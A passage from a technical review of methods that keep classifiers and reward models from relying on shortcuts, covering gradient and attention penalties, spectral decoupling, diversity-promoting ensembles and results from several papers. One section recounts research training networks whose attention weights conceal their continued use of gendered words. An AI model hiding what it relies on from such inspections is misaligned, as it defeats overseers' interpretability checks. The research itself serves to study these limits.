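$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2$$

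where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for example $n$. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if input $d$ is irrelevant for that example and 0 otherwise.

For a linear score, the input gradient is the weight vector, up to a factor shared by all features. Marking both features of the $(3y, y)$ data as irrelevant therefore works like weight decay and leaves the split at 9:1. Marking only the first feature keeps $w_1$ small and lets the second feature take over, and marking only the second does the opposite. So the information about which feature to use comes from the mask.

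Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in a random corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in training but was random in the test images. Their network scored 96% on ordinary digits but only 55% on these test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

In a second test, they made tiny coloured images that two rules classified equally well. One rule depended on whether the four corners had the same colour, the other on whether three pixels in the top row all had different colours. The network learned the corner rule every time they trained it from new random weights. After they penalised the corners, it learned the other rule, and at intermediate penalty strengths it used a mixture of both. Switching the network to the other rule required masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data,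 but 50 masked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

Ordinary validation data can't show how strong the penalty should be, because they contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues suggest increasing $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the classification loss are about the same size. They also point out that gradients can be close to zero far from the decision boundary. A large change, such as replacing the whole grey square, could therefore alter the prediction even when the gradient is small.

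Other researchers have applied the idea to words. Hate speech classifiers often react to identity terms such as "Muslim" or "gay", because these terms are common in the hateful training examples. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, listed 25 such terms and penalised each one's estimated contribution to the prediction. The classifier then raised fewer false alarms on *New York Times* articles that mention these groups. Words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" contributed more, so in this case the reliance moved to words related to hate speech.

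### Spectral decoupling

The penalty proposed in *Gradient Starvation* needs no list or mask. It acts on the model's outputs, adding the squared score of every training example to the loss:

$$\sum_i \log\big(1 + e^{-m_i}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i f_i^2$$

The penalty counters gradient starvation by stopping the margin from growing once $\sigma(-m) = \lambda m$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this happens at a margin of about 1.63, where $\sigma(-m)$, the factor that scales every update, is still 0.16, so the model can keep learning weaker features. Spectral decoupling restored the curved boundary that uses both axes on the two interlocking clouds of points, where the usual regularisers had failed.

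It does nothing for the split in the $(3y, y)$ data, however. The loss and the penalty both depend on the weights only through the margin $m = 3w_1 + w_2$. If $g(m)$ is their sum, its gradient is

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{w}}\, g(m) = g'(m)\,(3, 1)$$

Every step is still a multiple of $(3, 1)$, so the split remains 9:1. The penalty only stops the weights earlier, at about $(0.49, 0.16)$. If the first feature reverses, the margin is $-1.3$ and every prediction is still wrong, though less confident. The same holds for any other penalty that uses only the model's outputs on the training examples.

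The solution changes if the training data also include a single exception, $(-3y, y)$, where the first feature has the opposite sign from the label. The ideal margin is 1.63 for every example. By Puli and colleagues' equal-margins argument, the weights can reach it on both kinds of example only if $w_1 = 0$, so the model relies entirely on the second feature.

The published successes of spectral decoupling come from data in which the shortcut sometimes disagrees with the label. In one test, *Gradient Starvation* used coloured digits whose colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%, and label noise limits any method that ignores colour to 75%. The paper tuned every method on the test images, so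 68.4% shows what spectral decoupling can achieve with settings that a developer would not know in advance.

The network still used colour. When the experimenters removed the digits and left only the misleading colours, it was right 9.4% of the time, the same as the ordinary network. But it was much less confident in its answers, so when a digit was present, its shape could outweigh the colour.

The other main test was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with blond men making up 0.85% of the training data. With the penalty, accuracy on the worst group rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version of the penalty pulled the outputs toward a target value, and both the target and the penalty's strength were tuned separately for each hair colour. Group DRO, a method that uses gender labels to give more weight to the groups with the highest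 loss, reached 87.8% on the worst group.

### The collage test

Teney and colleagues compared several of these penalties on data without any exceptions. Each of their images is a collage of four blocks, showing a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. All four blocks match the label in every training image. Each of the four test sets keeps one block matched to the label and randomises the other three. For each penalty they trained 32 models and reported the best one on each test set, chosen with the test labels. Accuracy on the three harder blocks was as follows:

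| Training method | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Dropout | 54.8% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of gradients | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| Penalty on squared gradients | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| Spectral decoupling | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| Only this block predicts the label in training | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

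Guessing gives 50%. The last row shows that the network could learn each block when it had no alternative. A score of 50% doesn't prove that a model ignores a block completely, because a model that weights two features 9:1 would also score 50% on the weaker one if the stronger one were random. But a model that read all four blocks perfectly and gave them equal votes would be right about 69% of the time on each test set, counting ties as half. Even with dropout, the best of 32 models scored far below this on the house numbers.

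The $(3y, y)$ example suggests why. The output penalty can do little when the training data contains no exceptions, and a gradient penalty without a mask doesn't favour one block over another. Dropout can remove parts of the digit, but the model can probably still recognise it from the rest.

The same penalties helped a little on photographs of activities in unusual places, such as people climbing ice when the training pictures showed people climbing rock. A single model averaged 62.0% accuracy with ordinary training, 63.7% with a penalty on squared gradients and 64.3% with spectral decoupling. These classifiers took features from a pretrained image network as input, which may already have made the person's appearance easier to use.

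### Spread attention and spread reliance

Transformers offer another place for a penalty. In each layer, a token's new representation is a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens, and the weights, called attention, add up to 1. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, rewarded a classifier for spreading these weights. For token $i$ with attention weights $a_{ij}$, they compute the entropy and subtract it from the classification loss $\mathcal{L}_C$:

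$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C - \alpha\sum_{\ell} H^{\ell}$$

where $H^\ell$ is the average entropy of the tokens in layer $\ell$. Entropy is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and highest when every token gets the same share. In practice they first average the weights over the layer's parallel attention heads and flatten them with a softmax function. For a text of ten tokens, this narrows the possible range of the entropy from 0–2.30 to 2.23–2.30, so the effect of the penalty depends heavily on $\alpha$.

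Attanasio and colleagues wanted to stop hate speech classifiers from overreacting to identity terms without listing the terms. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model often used to classify text, and tested it on sentences made from templates such as "I love all ___" and "I hate all ___". Each identity term appeared equally often in hateful and harmless sentences. They measured how often the classifier gave a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one containing the same term, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

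The penalty raised this figure from 71.0% to 80.1% for a classifier trained on English tweets about women, and from 69.4% to 74.3% for one trained on English tweets about various groups. A classifier trained on Italian tweets about women went from 47.3% to 48.6%, still no better than chance, although it did well on ordinary Italian test tweets. Kennedy and colleagues' method reached 78.1% on the first dataset with its full list of terms. When Attanasio and colleagues removed "woman" and "women" from the list, the figure fell to 68.6%, below BERT with no correction.

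*Weigh Your Own Words* (2023) extended the entropy penalty to language models that write replies to hate speech. These models generate text from left to right, so the penalty covers only the tokens before the current one. The goal was to make the replies more specific, not to make a classifier rely on more features.

The template results are evidence that the English classifiers relied less on identity terms. The rise in entropy alone would not show this, because attention weights can be a poor guide to what a model uses. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention with a gradient-based importance score, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two measures put the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For recurrent networks, which mix information between neighbouring words before applying attention, the average correlation was 0.37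 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. For simpler networks that process each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both.

They also looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative review, the network attended mainly to the word "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for these alternative weights separately for each text, which doesn't show that any single trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to have attention as different as possible from the original, and proposed a small diagnostic network for judging whether a set of attention weights is meaningful.

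Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, also trained whole models, with a penalty on attention to a chosen set of words:

$$-\lambda\log\big(1 - \boldsymbol{\alpha}^\top\mathbf{m}\big)$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ contains the attention weights and $\mathbf{m}$ is 1 for the chosen words and 0 for the others. In one task, the label was the gender of a biography's subject, which the researchers assigned from the pronouns. A simple network gave gendered words 99.2% of its attention and reached 100% accuracy. With the penalty, those words received only 0.8% of the attention, but accuracy was still 99.2%. Without the words in the text, accuracy was only 66.8%, so the penalized network must still have been using them.

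Such a network can compensate by making the vectors for those words longer. Each vector is multiplied by its attention weight before it reaches the output, so when the weight falls from 0.992 to 0.008, a vector 124 times as long has the same effect. Recurrent networks can compensate more easily, by copying the information into the representations of neighbouring words. In one recurrent network, attention to gendered words fell below one millionth with no loss of accuracy.

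The trick failed when the forbidden words were an entire film review next to an unrelated sentence. A strong penalty cut the simple network's attention to the review from 48.4% to 8.7%, and accuracy fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, about the level of guessing. The network's reliance on the review had therefore fallen along with its attention. An attention penalty can reduce reliance, but only a test that changes the words themselves can confirm that it did.

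### When two shortcuts fail together

Suppose a penalty does achieve an even spread, and a reward model gives equal weight to quality, length and confident tone. In training, the better answer in each pair is one unit higher on all three. Its lead in score depends on how many of the features reverse later:

| New pairs | Quality | Length | Confidence | Lead of the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
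| Same as training | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| Length reverses | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Length and confidence reverse | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The model picks the better answer when one shortcut reverses but the worse answer when both do, even though quality still favors the better one. With $n$ equally weighted features, of which $k$ reverse, the better answer leads by $n - 2k$, so the model fails once more than half of the features reverse.

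Spreading reliance helps more when the shortcuts fail independently than when they fail together. If length and confidence each reverse independently in 20% of pairs, both reverse in 4% of pairs. If they always reverse together, the model is wrong in 20% of pairs, as often as a model that uses length alone. To be right when both reverse, it would have to give quality more weight than the two shortcuts combined, which an even spread rules out.

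Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found a similar pattern in images. They pasted cars onto backgrounds and added a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task was to tell city cars from country cars. The background and the object each matched the car in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both were wrong in only 0.25%. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method lost when the background, the object or both didn't match the car:

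| Method | Shortcut information in training | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Spectral decoupling | None | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 |
| Group DRO | Background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | Types of shortcut | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

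The ordinary network already used several features. It stayed fairly accurate when one cue was wrong, but its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 28.4% when both were wrong. Spectral decoupling roughly halved this drop without using shortcut labels in training, one of the better results for a penalty on a single model, but it hardly changed the drop from a wrong background. All the methods benefited somewhat from shortcut labels, because Li and colleagues used validation images with these labels to decide when to stop training.

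The group DRO results show that correcting only the shortcut a developer knows about can make the loss from another shortcut worse. Training with background labels reduced the loss from a wrong background but increased the loss from a wrong object to 2.4 times its size under ordinary training. Object labels had the reverse effect. Labels for both shortcuts reduced both losses but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by six points.

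This can happen if we extend the $(3y, y)$ data to three features, $(3y, 2y, y)$, where the first two are shortcuts. Ordinary training divides the margin among them in the ratio 9:4:1, so the second shortcut supplies 29% of it. If a penalty removes the first feature, the other two keep their 4:1 ratio, and the second shortcut's share rises to 80%. The intended feature's share also rises, but only to 20%.

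Methods that infer the shortcut from an early stage of training had the same problem. After one pass through the data, the car network's predictions mostly followed the background, and after the second they followed the object more. EIIL infers groups from a partly trained model, so using the model from the first pass reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object, and using the model from the second pass had the opposite effect.

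Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble did best when both cues were wrong. For each known shortcut, it trains a separate final layer on images altered to break that shortcut, for example by swapping the backgrounds. Another classifier decides how much weight each layer gets. This doesn't require a label for every image, but the developer has to know which kinds of shortcut exist and how to alter them.

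Li and colleagues also studied a shortcut already present in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Many of its pictures of cardboard boxes carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on all the test images, the accuracy of a common image network fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. In a related test that retrained only the network's last layer, spectral decoupling didn't reduce the drop in accuracy. Large pretrained models lost much less accuracy, but all of them lost some. CLIP, which learns from images paired with text from the web, lost about 4 points. Some of the box pictures in a public dataset used to train versions of CLIP also have watermarks.

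*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) surveys language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. One open problem it lists is shortcuts that occur together, especially when nobody knows what they are. Lamparth and colleagues' experiment with a length penalty suggests that reward models face the same problem.

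## Planted-shortcut experiments on penalising similar models

When the developer can't name the shortcut and no training example contradicts it, penalties on a single model help little. The alternative is to train several models and penalise them for relying on the same features, in the hope that one of them learns the intended feature. Teney and colleagues tested such a penalty on their collages.

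### The gradient-alignment penalty

Teney and colleagues train $n$ classifiers $g_1, \dots, g_n$ at the same time, from different random starting weights but on the same labelled examples. If $\mathbf{h}_k$ is the input for example $k$ and $\mathcal{L}(g_i)$ is the ordinary classification loss of classifier $i$, training minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(g_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_k \nabla g_i(\mathbf{h}_k) \cdot \nabla g_j(\mathbf{h}_k)$$

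The second term sums the dot products of the classifiers' input gradients over every pair of classifiers and every training example. A dot product is large when the same small changes to the input raise both outputs. With several classes, each classifier's gradient is the gradient of its highest class score. The input can be raw pixels or the output of a pretrained network that all the classifiers share. With a shared network, extra classifiers take little compute, and Teney and colleagues ran all their experiments on one laptop.

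The penalty uses only training examples, but it also affects predictions elsewhere. For an input $\mathbf{h}$ near a training example $\mathbf{h}_k$, a first-order approximation gives

$$g_i(\mathbf{h}) \approx g_i(\mathbf{h}_k) + (\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{h}_k) \cdot \nabla g_i(\mathbf{h}_k)$$

All the classifiers have to fit the label of $\mathbf{h}_k$, so the first term is about the same for each of them. The penalty makes their gradients differ, so the second term differs, and the difference grows as $\mathbf{h}$ moves away from $\mathbf{h}_k$. But the approximation is reliable only near training examples, and a picture with a misleading background may be far from all of them.

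Teney and colleagues also argue that the extra models will tend to be more complex than an ordinary model, because simplicity bias already puts the ordinary model at the simple end of the range of possible solutions. This helps if the shortcut is simpler than the intended feature, but if the intended feature is simpler, most of the extra models will be worse than the ordinary one.

### Two linear models

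For a linear score, the input gradient is the weight vector, so the penalty on two models is proportional to $\mathbf{w}_A \cdot \mathbf{w}_B$. On the $(3y, y)$ data, ordinary training reaches a margin of 1 with weights of $(0.3, 0.1)$. Adding a multiple of $(1, -3)$ to these weights leaves the margin unchanged, because $3 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot (-3) = 0$. Two models can therefore move apart without any increase in the classification loss:

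$$\mathbf{w}_A = (0.3, 0.1) + s(1, -3), \qquad \mathbf{w}_B = (0.3, 0.1) - s(1, -3), \qquad \mathbf{w}_A \cdot \mathbf{w}_B = 0.1 - 10s^2$$

| $s$ | Weights of A | Weights of B | Dot product | B's margin if the first feature reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| 0.1 | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.1, 0.7) | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | (0.6, −0.8) | (0, 1) | −0.8 | 1.0 |

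In every row, both models have a margin of 1 on every training example. As $s$ grows, B relies more on the second feature, and from $s \approx 0.13$ it is right even on inputs where the first feature reverses. Model A gets worse on those inputs as $s$ grows.

The average of the two weight vectors is $(0.3, 0.1)$ in every row, so an ensemble that averages the two scores would make the same errors as a single ordinary model. The penalty has produced a better model, but the developer still needs a labelled example such as $(-3, 1)$ to identify it.

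### Locally independent ensembles

Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) had already used a very similar penalty in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, to make the members of an ensemble behave differently where there are no training data. Teney and colleagues found this work only after writing their own paper.

Ross and colleagues call two models $f$ and $g$ locally independent at an input $\mathbf{x}$ if a small step in the direction that raises $g$ fastest leaves $f$ unchanged. For a step of size $\epsilon$ times the gradient of $g$,

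$$f(\mathbf{x} + \epsilon \nabla g) - f(\mathbf{x}) \approx \epsilon\, \nabla f \cdot \nabla g$$

so the two gradients have to be perpendicular. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos^2(\nabla f, \nabla g) = \frac{(\nabla f \cdot \nabla g)^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2\, \|\nabla g\|^2}$$

Adding a little random noise to the input changes both outputs, and the cosine is the correlation between those changes. Unlike the plain dot product, the squared cosine doesn't fall just because the gradients shrink, and it is smallest when they are perpendicular rather than opposed.

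Two models with perpendicular gradients can still fail together. In the table above, the weights are perpendicular at $s = 0.1$, but both models are still wrong if the first feature reverses. This happens because the features have different scales. When the data are rescaled to $(y, y)$, the same procedure gives weights of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so each model uses a different feature. Ross and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to relative scale and recommend standardising the inputs first. Standardising is easy for a table of measurements, but harder for features that a network has to extract from text or images.

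They tested the method on five small public datasets, training on the half of the examples closest to the average and testing on the more distant half. They measured AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Compared with a random ensemble, the penalty raised AUC from 0.87 to 0.96 on radar data and from 0.92 to 0.96 on mushroom descriptions. On the other three datasets the difference was at most 0.01. They chose the penalty's strength and the number of models on validation examples from the more distant half, so the method had some labelled data from that half.

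In another test, Ross and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care. With 1,000 training examples, the penalty raised AUC from 0.684 to 0.711. With the full dataset of about a million, ensembles trained with and without the penalty both reached 0.750, and the weakest penalty tried did best in validation. The researchers suggest that more rules fit a small dataset, so a diversity penalty can have more effect.

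The separate models also helped doctors see which measurements overlapped. Ordinary networks tended to link high creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, to a slightly lower risk of death, which puzzled the clinicians. When Ross and colleagues trained two locally independent models, one linked high creatinine to a higher risk of death. The ordinary networks had apparently been relying on other signs of kidney failure that rise and fall with creatinine.

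*Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (2023) also trains ensemble members to have different input gradients and reports higher accuracy than other ensembles on corrupted images.

### The collage test

The four-block collages are a harder test, because their training images contain no exceptions. The table gives the accuracy of the best model on each test set, where only one block still predicts the label:

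| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% | 62.7% |
| 8 models with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 73.7% |
| 32 models with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% | 76.9% |
| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% | 78.5% |
| Only this block predicts the label in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% | 83.9% |

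The 32 ordinary models all used the digit and ignored the rest, so different random seeds did not make the models usefully different. With the penalty, every set of 32 included models that used each of the four blocks. Dropout, the best of the single-model methods, averaged only 65.3%.

Each row can combine the results of four different models, so no single model achieved these averages. In a more detailed run, the best model on house numbers scored 79.3% on them but 51.0% on digits and 51.4% on photographs. The penalty therefore led different models to use different features, rather than making any model use more features. Even in large sets, more models used the digit or the clothing than the other two blocks.

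Training the models together mattered. Teney and colleagues first trained them one after another, penalising each for resembling earlier ones, but each new model switched to another pixel of the digit and never moved to a different block. They also tried other measures of similarity, including cosine distance, and none worked better than the plain dot product.

### Activities and drawing styles

Teney and colleagues ran two further tests on more natural images. In the first, on activities in unusual places, they trained 64 small classifiers on pretrained features:

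| Training | Average single model | Ensemble of all 64 | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Penalty on squared gradients | 63.7% | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| Spectral decoupling | 64.3% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Gradient-alignment penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |

The ensemble improved from 63.1% to 66.1% without anyone choosing a model from the set. Teney and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, in which the more complex features happen to be the better ones, and say the method doesn't always bring this benefit. Most of the gain doesn't require diversity, since two penalties that act on each model separately did nearly as well. The alignment penalty can itself shrink the gradients, which may account for part of its effect.

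The second test used PACS, a collection of art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The models train on three styles and are tested on the fourth. Unlike some methods for such data, which make gradients from different environments agree, the alignment penalty doesn't need style labels. With the penalty, accuracy averaged over the four test styles rose from 82.9% to 84.2% for the best of 64 models, from 82.0% to 82.9% for the average model, and from 82.0% to 82.5% for the ensemble. The best model's accuracy rose most on cartoons, from 78.7% to 81.1%, and stayed at 96.2% on photographs.

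These gains are much smaller than on the collages, probably because the pretrained features already make more than one cue easy to use.

### Choosing a model

For the collage averages and the best-model results, Teney and colleagues used the test labels to pick the best model in each set, which is called oracle selection. They defend this as a way to measure how good a model the penalty can produce, separately from the problem of choosing one. The comparison with ordinary training is fair in one respect, because the best ordinary model was also picked from 32 or 64. But a method that spreads accuracies more widely will tend to produce a better best model even if the average stays the same, and on PACS the penalty produced both better and worse models than ordinary training did.

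To check that the best PACS model's result wasn't luck, Teney and colleagues took the model that did best on art paintings and used it to detect horses and people in a different image collection. Its AUC was 79.7%, against 74.6% for the best ordinary model. Its advantage therefore held on new data, although selecting it still required labelled paintings.

Teney and colleagues also used the labels of the activity test images to set the strength of the penalty, because they found no reliable way to set it without them. Even the ensemble's 66.1% therefore depends on information from the new conditions. They tuned the competing penalties in the same way.

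Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, give a clearer idea of how much the choice contributes. They applied a similar penalty to the attention heads of a single image transformer, so that different heads would rely on different features. One of their tests was Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird in training. They could also switch off every head but one, choosing the head with labelled images from the shifted data:

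| Training | All heads | Best head only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Penalty between heads | 83.9% | 88.0% |

The penalty alone added only half a point. Choosing a head added 2.3 points to the ordinary network and 4.1 points to the one with the penalty. The penalty helped mainly by producing better heads to choose from.

The labels have to come from the right conditions, but a developer may not need many. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) tested models on detecting tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. The best model for the validation hospitals was usually not the best for the test hospitals. However, when the researchers set aside 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, the models' accuracy on that sample correlated with their accuracy on the test set at 0.9987. Without any labels, an expert could inspect which parts of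 the input each model uses, which works for an image block but is harder for a feature such as helpfulness.

### Differences that don't matter

Two models can have very different gradients and still make the same predictions. Suppose the $(3y, y)$ inputs have a third coordinate that is always zero, both in training and in use. The weight vectors $(0.3, 0.1, 0.32)$ and $(0.3, 0.1, -0.32)$ have a dot product of about zero, so the two models seem independent. But the third weight never affects the score, and both models fail if the first feature reverses.

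Natural images leave a lot of room for this because they occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. In the follow-up paper, Teney and colleagues found that the penalty often produced models that each relied on one or a few isolated pixels. They repeated the collage test with 8 models and got an average of only 64.2%, compared with 73.7% in the original paper, so the method's success with few models depends on details of the set-up. With 128 models, the average rose to 79.2%. The squared cosine reached only 71.9%, even with 1,024 models.

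Their solution was a second penalty, which discourages a model $f$ from reacting to changes that don't occur in natural images:

$$\big\| P_{\mathbf{x}} \nabla f(\mathbf{x}) - \nabla f(\mathbf{x}) \big\|^2$$

Here $P_{\mathbf{x}}$ keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which real images vary. Teney and colleagues learned these directions from unlabelled images, using a network that compresses each collage into 24 numbers. With both penalties, 8 models averaged 76.2%. The researchers then switched off the penalties and trained each model further on the pixels to which it was more sensitive than any other model was. This raised the average to 84.8%, close to the 85.5% that these networks could reach when only one block was predictive.

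The unlabelled images included the test collages, in which the blocks vary independently. This was probably important because the $(3y, y)$ training data vary only in the direction $(3, 1)$, so learning the directions from those data would force the same gradient direction on every model. Like methods that make models disagree in their outputs, the second penalty therefore needs unlabelled inputs on which the features disagree.

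A related problem arises when a representation contains several copies of a shortcut. If the inputs are $(3y, 3y, y)$, one model can use only the first coordinate and another only the second. Their gradients are perpendicular, but both models rely on the same shortcut. Teney and colleagues advise against training a shared feature extractor with the penalty because the extractor could satisfy it by copying one feature into several channels. Developers who train several reward models on top of one language model would face the same risk if they also trained the language model with the penalty.

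The opposite problem occurs when a representation mixes two features. If a pretrained network outputs only the sum of quality and length, no classifier trained on that output can use quality without length, however many the developer trains.

The number of models also matters. If there are too few, a single model may combine the intended feature with a shortcut, and if there are too many, the penalty may split the intended feature among several models, none of which is good on its own. When inputs have $D$ dimensions, at most $D$ models can have gradients that are all perpendicular to each other. In the follow-up collage test, 4 to 24 models worked well but more than 24 did not, which matched the researchers' estimate that the collages vary in about 24 independent ways. For most real tasks, nobody knows the right number in advance.

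### Forbidding features that earlier models used

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tried to build diversity without extra data or a pretrained model, and then tested whether the approach works on larger tasks. The first method trains models one after another. At the end of each round, Yunis takes every weight matrix and finds the three input directions to which it responds most strongly, its top singular vectors. If the columns of $V$ hold all the directions collected so far, the next model can change its weights $W$ only through the modified gradient

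$$\nabla W \leftarrow \nabla W\,(I - VV^\top)$$

which removes any part of an update that would use an earlier direction. This is a hard constraint instead of a penalty.

Yunis tested the method on MNIST-CIFAR, where a digit and a vehicle both determine the label. In early rounds, giving test images the wrong digit produced an error rate of almost 100%, while giving them the wrong vehicle had almost no effect. In the middle rounds, the models used finer and finer details of the digit, and they turned to the vehicle only after the constraint had blocked most of those details. By the late rounds they had come to rely on the vehicle, and the wrong one produced an error rate of more than 70%. Teney and colleagues' sequential models failed in a similar way, moving from pixel to pixel, but Yunis continued until little of the digit was left. The final models were also less accurate on ordinary test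 images, so the method would be harmful if the first feature the model learned was the intended one.

The same idea failed when Yunis treated all the weights as one long vector and only required updates to be perpendicular to earlier ones. In a space with so many dimensions, a model can easily meet that requirement without learning anything new.

### Larger images and language

For a larger test, Yunis trained networks on small versions of the ImageNet photographs. A linear classifier then used their internal features to sort a different collection of images, CIFAR-100, into 100 classes:

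| Networks | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Random ensemble | 29.8% |
| Ensemble with forbidden directions | 30.4% |
| Ensemble with a representation-similarity penalty | 35.7% |

Forbidding directions hardly improved on a random ensemble. Yunis suspected that the later networks had learned the same features again in a different arrangement, for example by moving them to other neurons. To check, Yunis measured the networks' similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA). This method runs the same batch of examples through two networks and computes, for each network, a table of how similar it makes each pair of examples. If the tables are $K$ and $L$, then

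$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{a,b} K_{ab} L_{ab}}{\sqrt{\sum_{a,b} K_{ab}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{a,b} L_{ab}^2}}$$

Rearranging the neurons doesn't change these tables, so CKA can detect the same features in different neurons. By this measure, the networks with forbidden directions were about as similar to each other as those in a random ensemble.

Yunis then used CKA itself as the penalty, comparing each new network with a randomly chosen earlier one. This raised accuracy from 29.8% to 35.7%. But the linear classifier learned from labelled CIFAR-100 images, so the result shows that the ensemble's features contained more useful information, not that a classifier trained without such labels would avoid a shortcut.

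The gain disappeared with language models. Yunis trained small transformers on simple stories and tested ensembles of them on articles from Simple English Wikipedia, measuring the cross-entropy loss on the next token. Lower is better:

| How the ensemble's members were trained | Loss on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Different random seeds only | 7.68 |
| CKA penalty, five versions | 7.69 to 7.72 |
| Penalty for similar output probabilities, three versions | 7.66 to 7.69 |
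| More weight on tokens that earlier models got wrong, two versions | 7.65 to 7.66 |
| More weight on tokens where earlier models were unsure, two versions | 7.65 |

The uncertainties were mostly 0.02 or 0.03, so Yunis counts none of the twelve versions as an improvement. Weighting ensemble members according to their confidence or their disagreement with the rest didn't help either.

Yunis explains the failure of the CKA penalty by comparing the models' gradients for the prediction task. In the image networks, the penalty made both the representations and these gradients less similar. In the language models, it made the representations less similar but left the gradients as similar as before, so the models satisfied the penalty without changing how they made their predictions. Yunis suggests that image classification leaves room for a network to represent examples differently, because there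 are few classes and the network can fit them all. Predicting text uses much more of a model's capacity, and its training error never reaches zero.

That explanation doesn't cover the methods that act on the outputs directly, and Yunis is unsure why they failed. The methods may not distinguish correct new predictions from wrong ones, so useful and harmful differences cancel out. Or the hardest tokens may already determine most of what a model learns, so giving them more weight produces much the same model.

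The language experiment is a limited guide to reward models. If Yunis measured the loss in natural logarithms, a loss of 7.68 is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 2,200 tokens, so all these models did very badly on Wikipedia. Unlike most reward models, they also started from random weights and learned to predict text.

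## Planted-shortcut experiments on disagreement over unlabelled data

The gradient-alignment penalty compares models only at the training examples, so two models can satisfy it and still make the same predictions on all later inputs. A more direct approach is to penalise the models for giving the same answers on new inputs. These inputs are easy to collect because they don't need labels, but they must include some where the shortcut and the intended feature predict different answers.

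### Disagree first, then choose

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes a two-stage method. Its example is a classifier for cows and camels whose training photographs always show cows on grass and camels on sand. In the first stage, the developer trains several classifiers to fit all the labels but give different answers on unlabelled photographs, some of which show cows on sand. One classifier may use the animal and another the background. In the second stage, the developer gets the correct label for a photograph on which the classifiers disagree, and keeps the classifier that was right.

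For the $(3y, y)$ data, the unlabelled inputs would include $(3, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$, on which a model that uses only the first feature disagrees with one that uses only the second. Choosing between the two models still requires a label.

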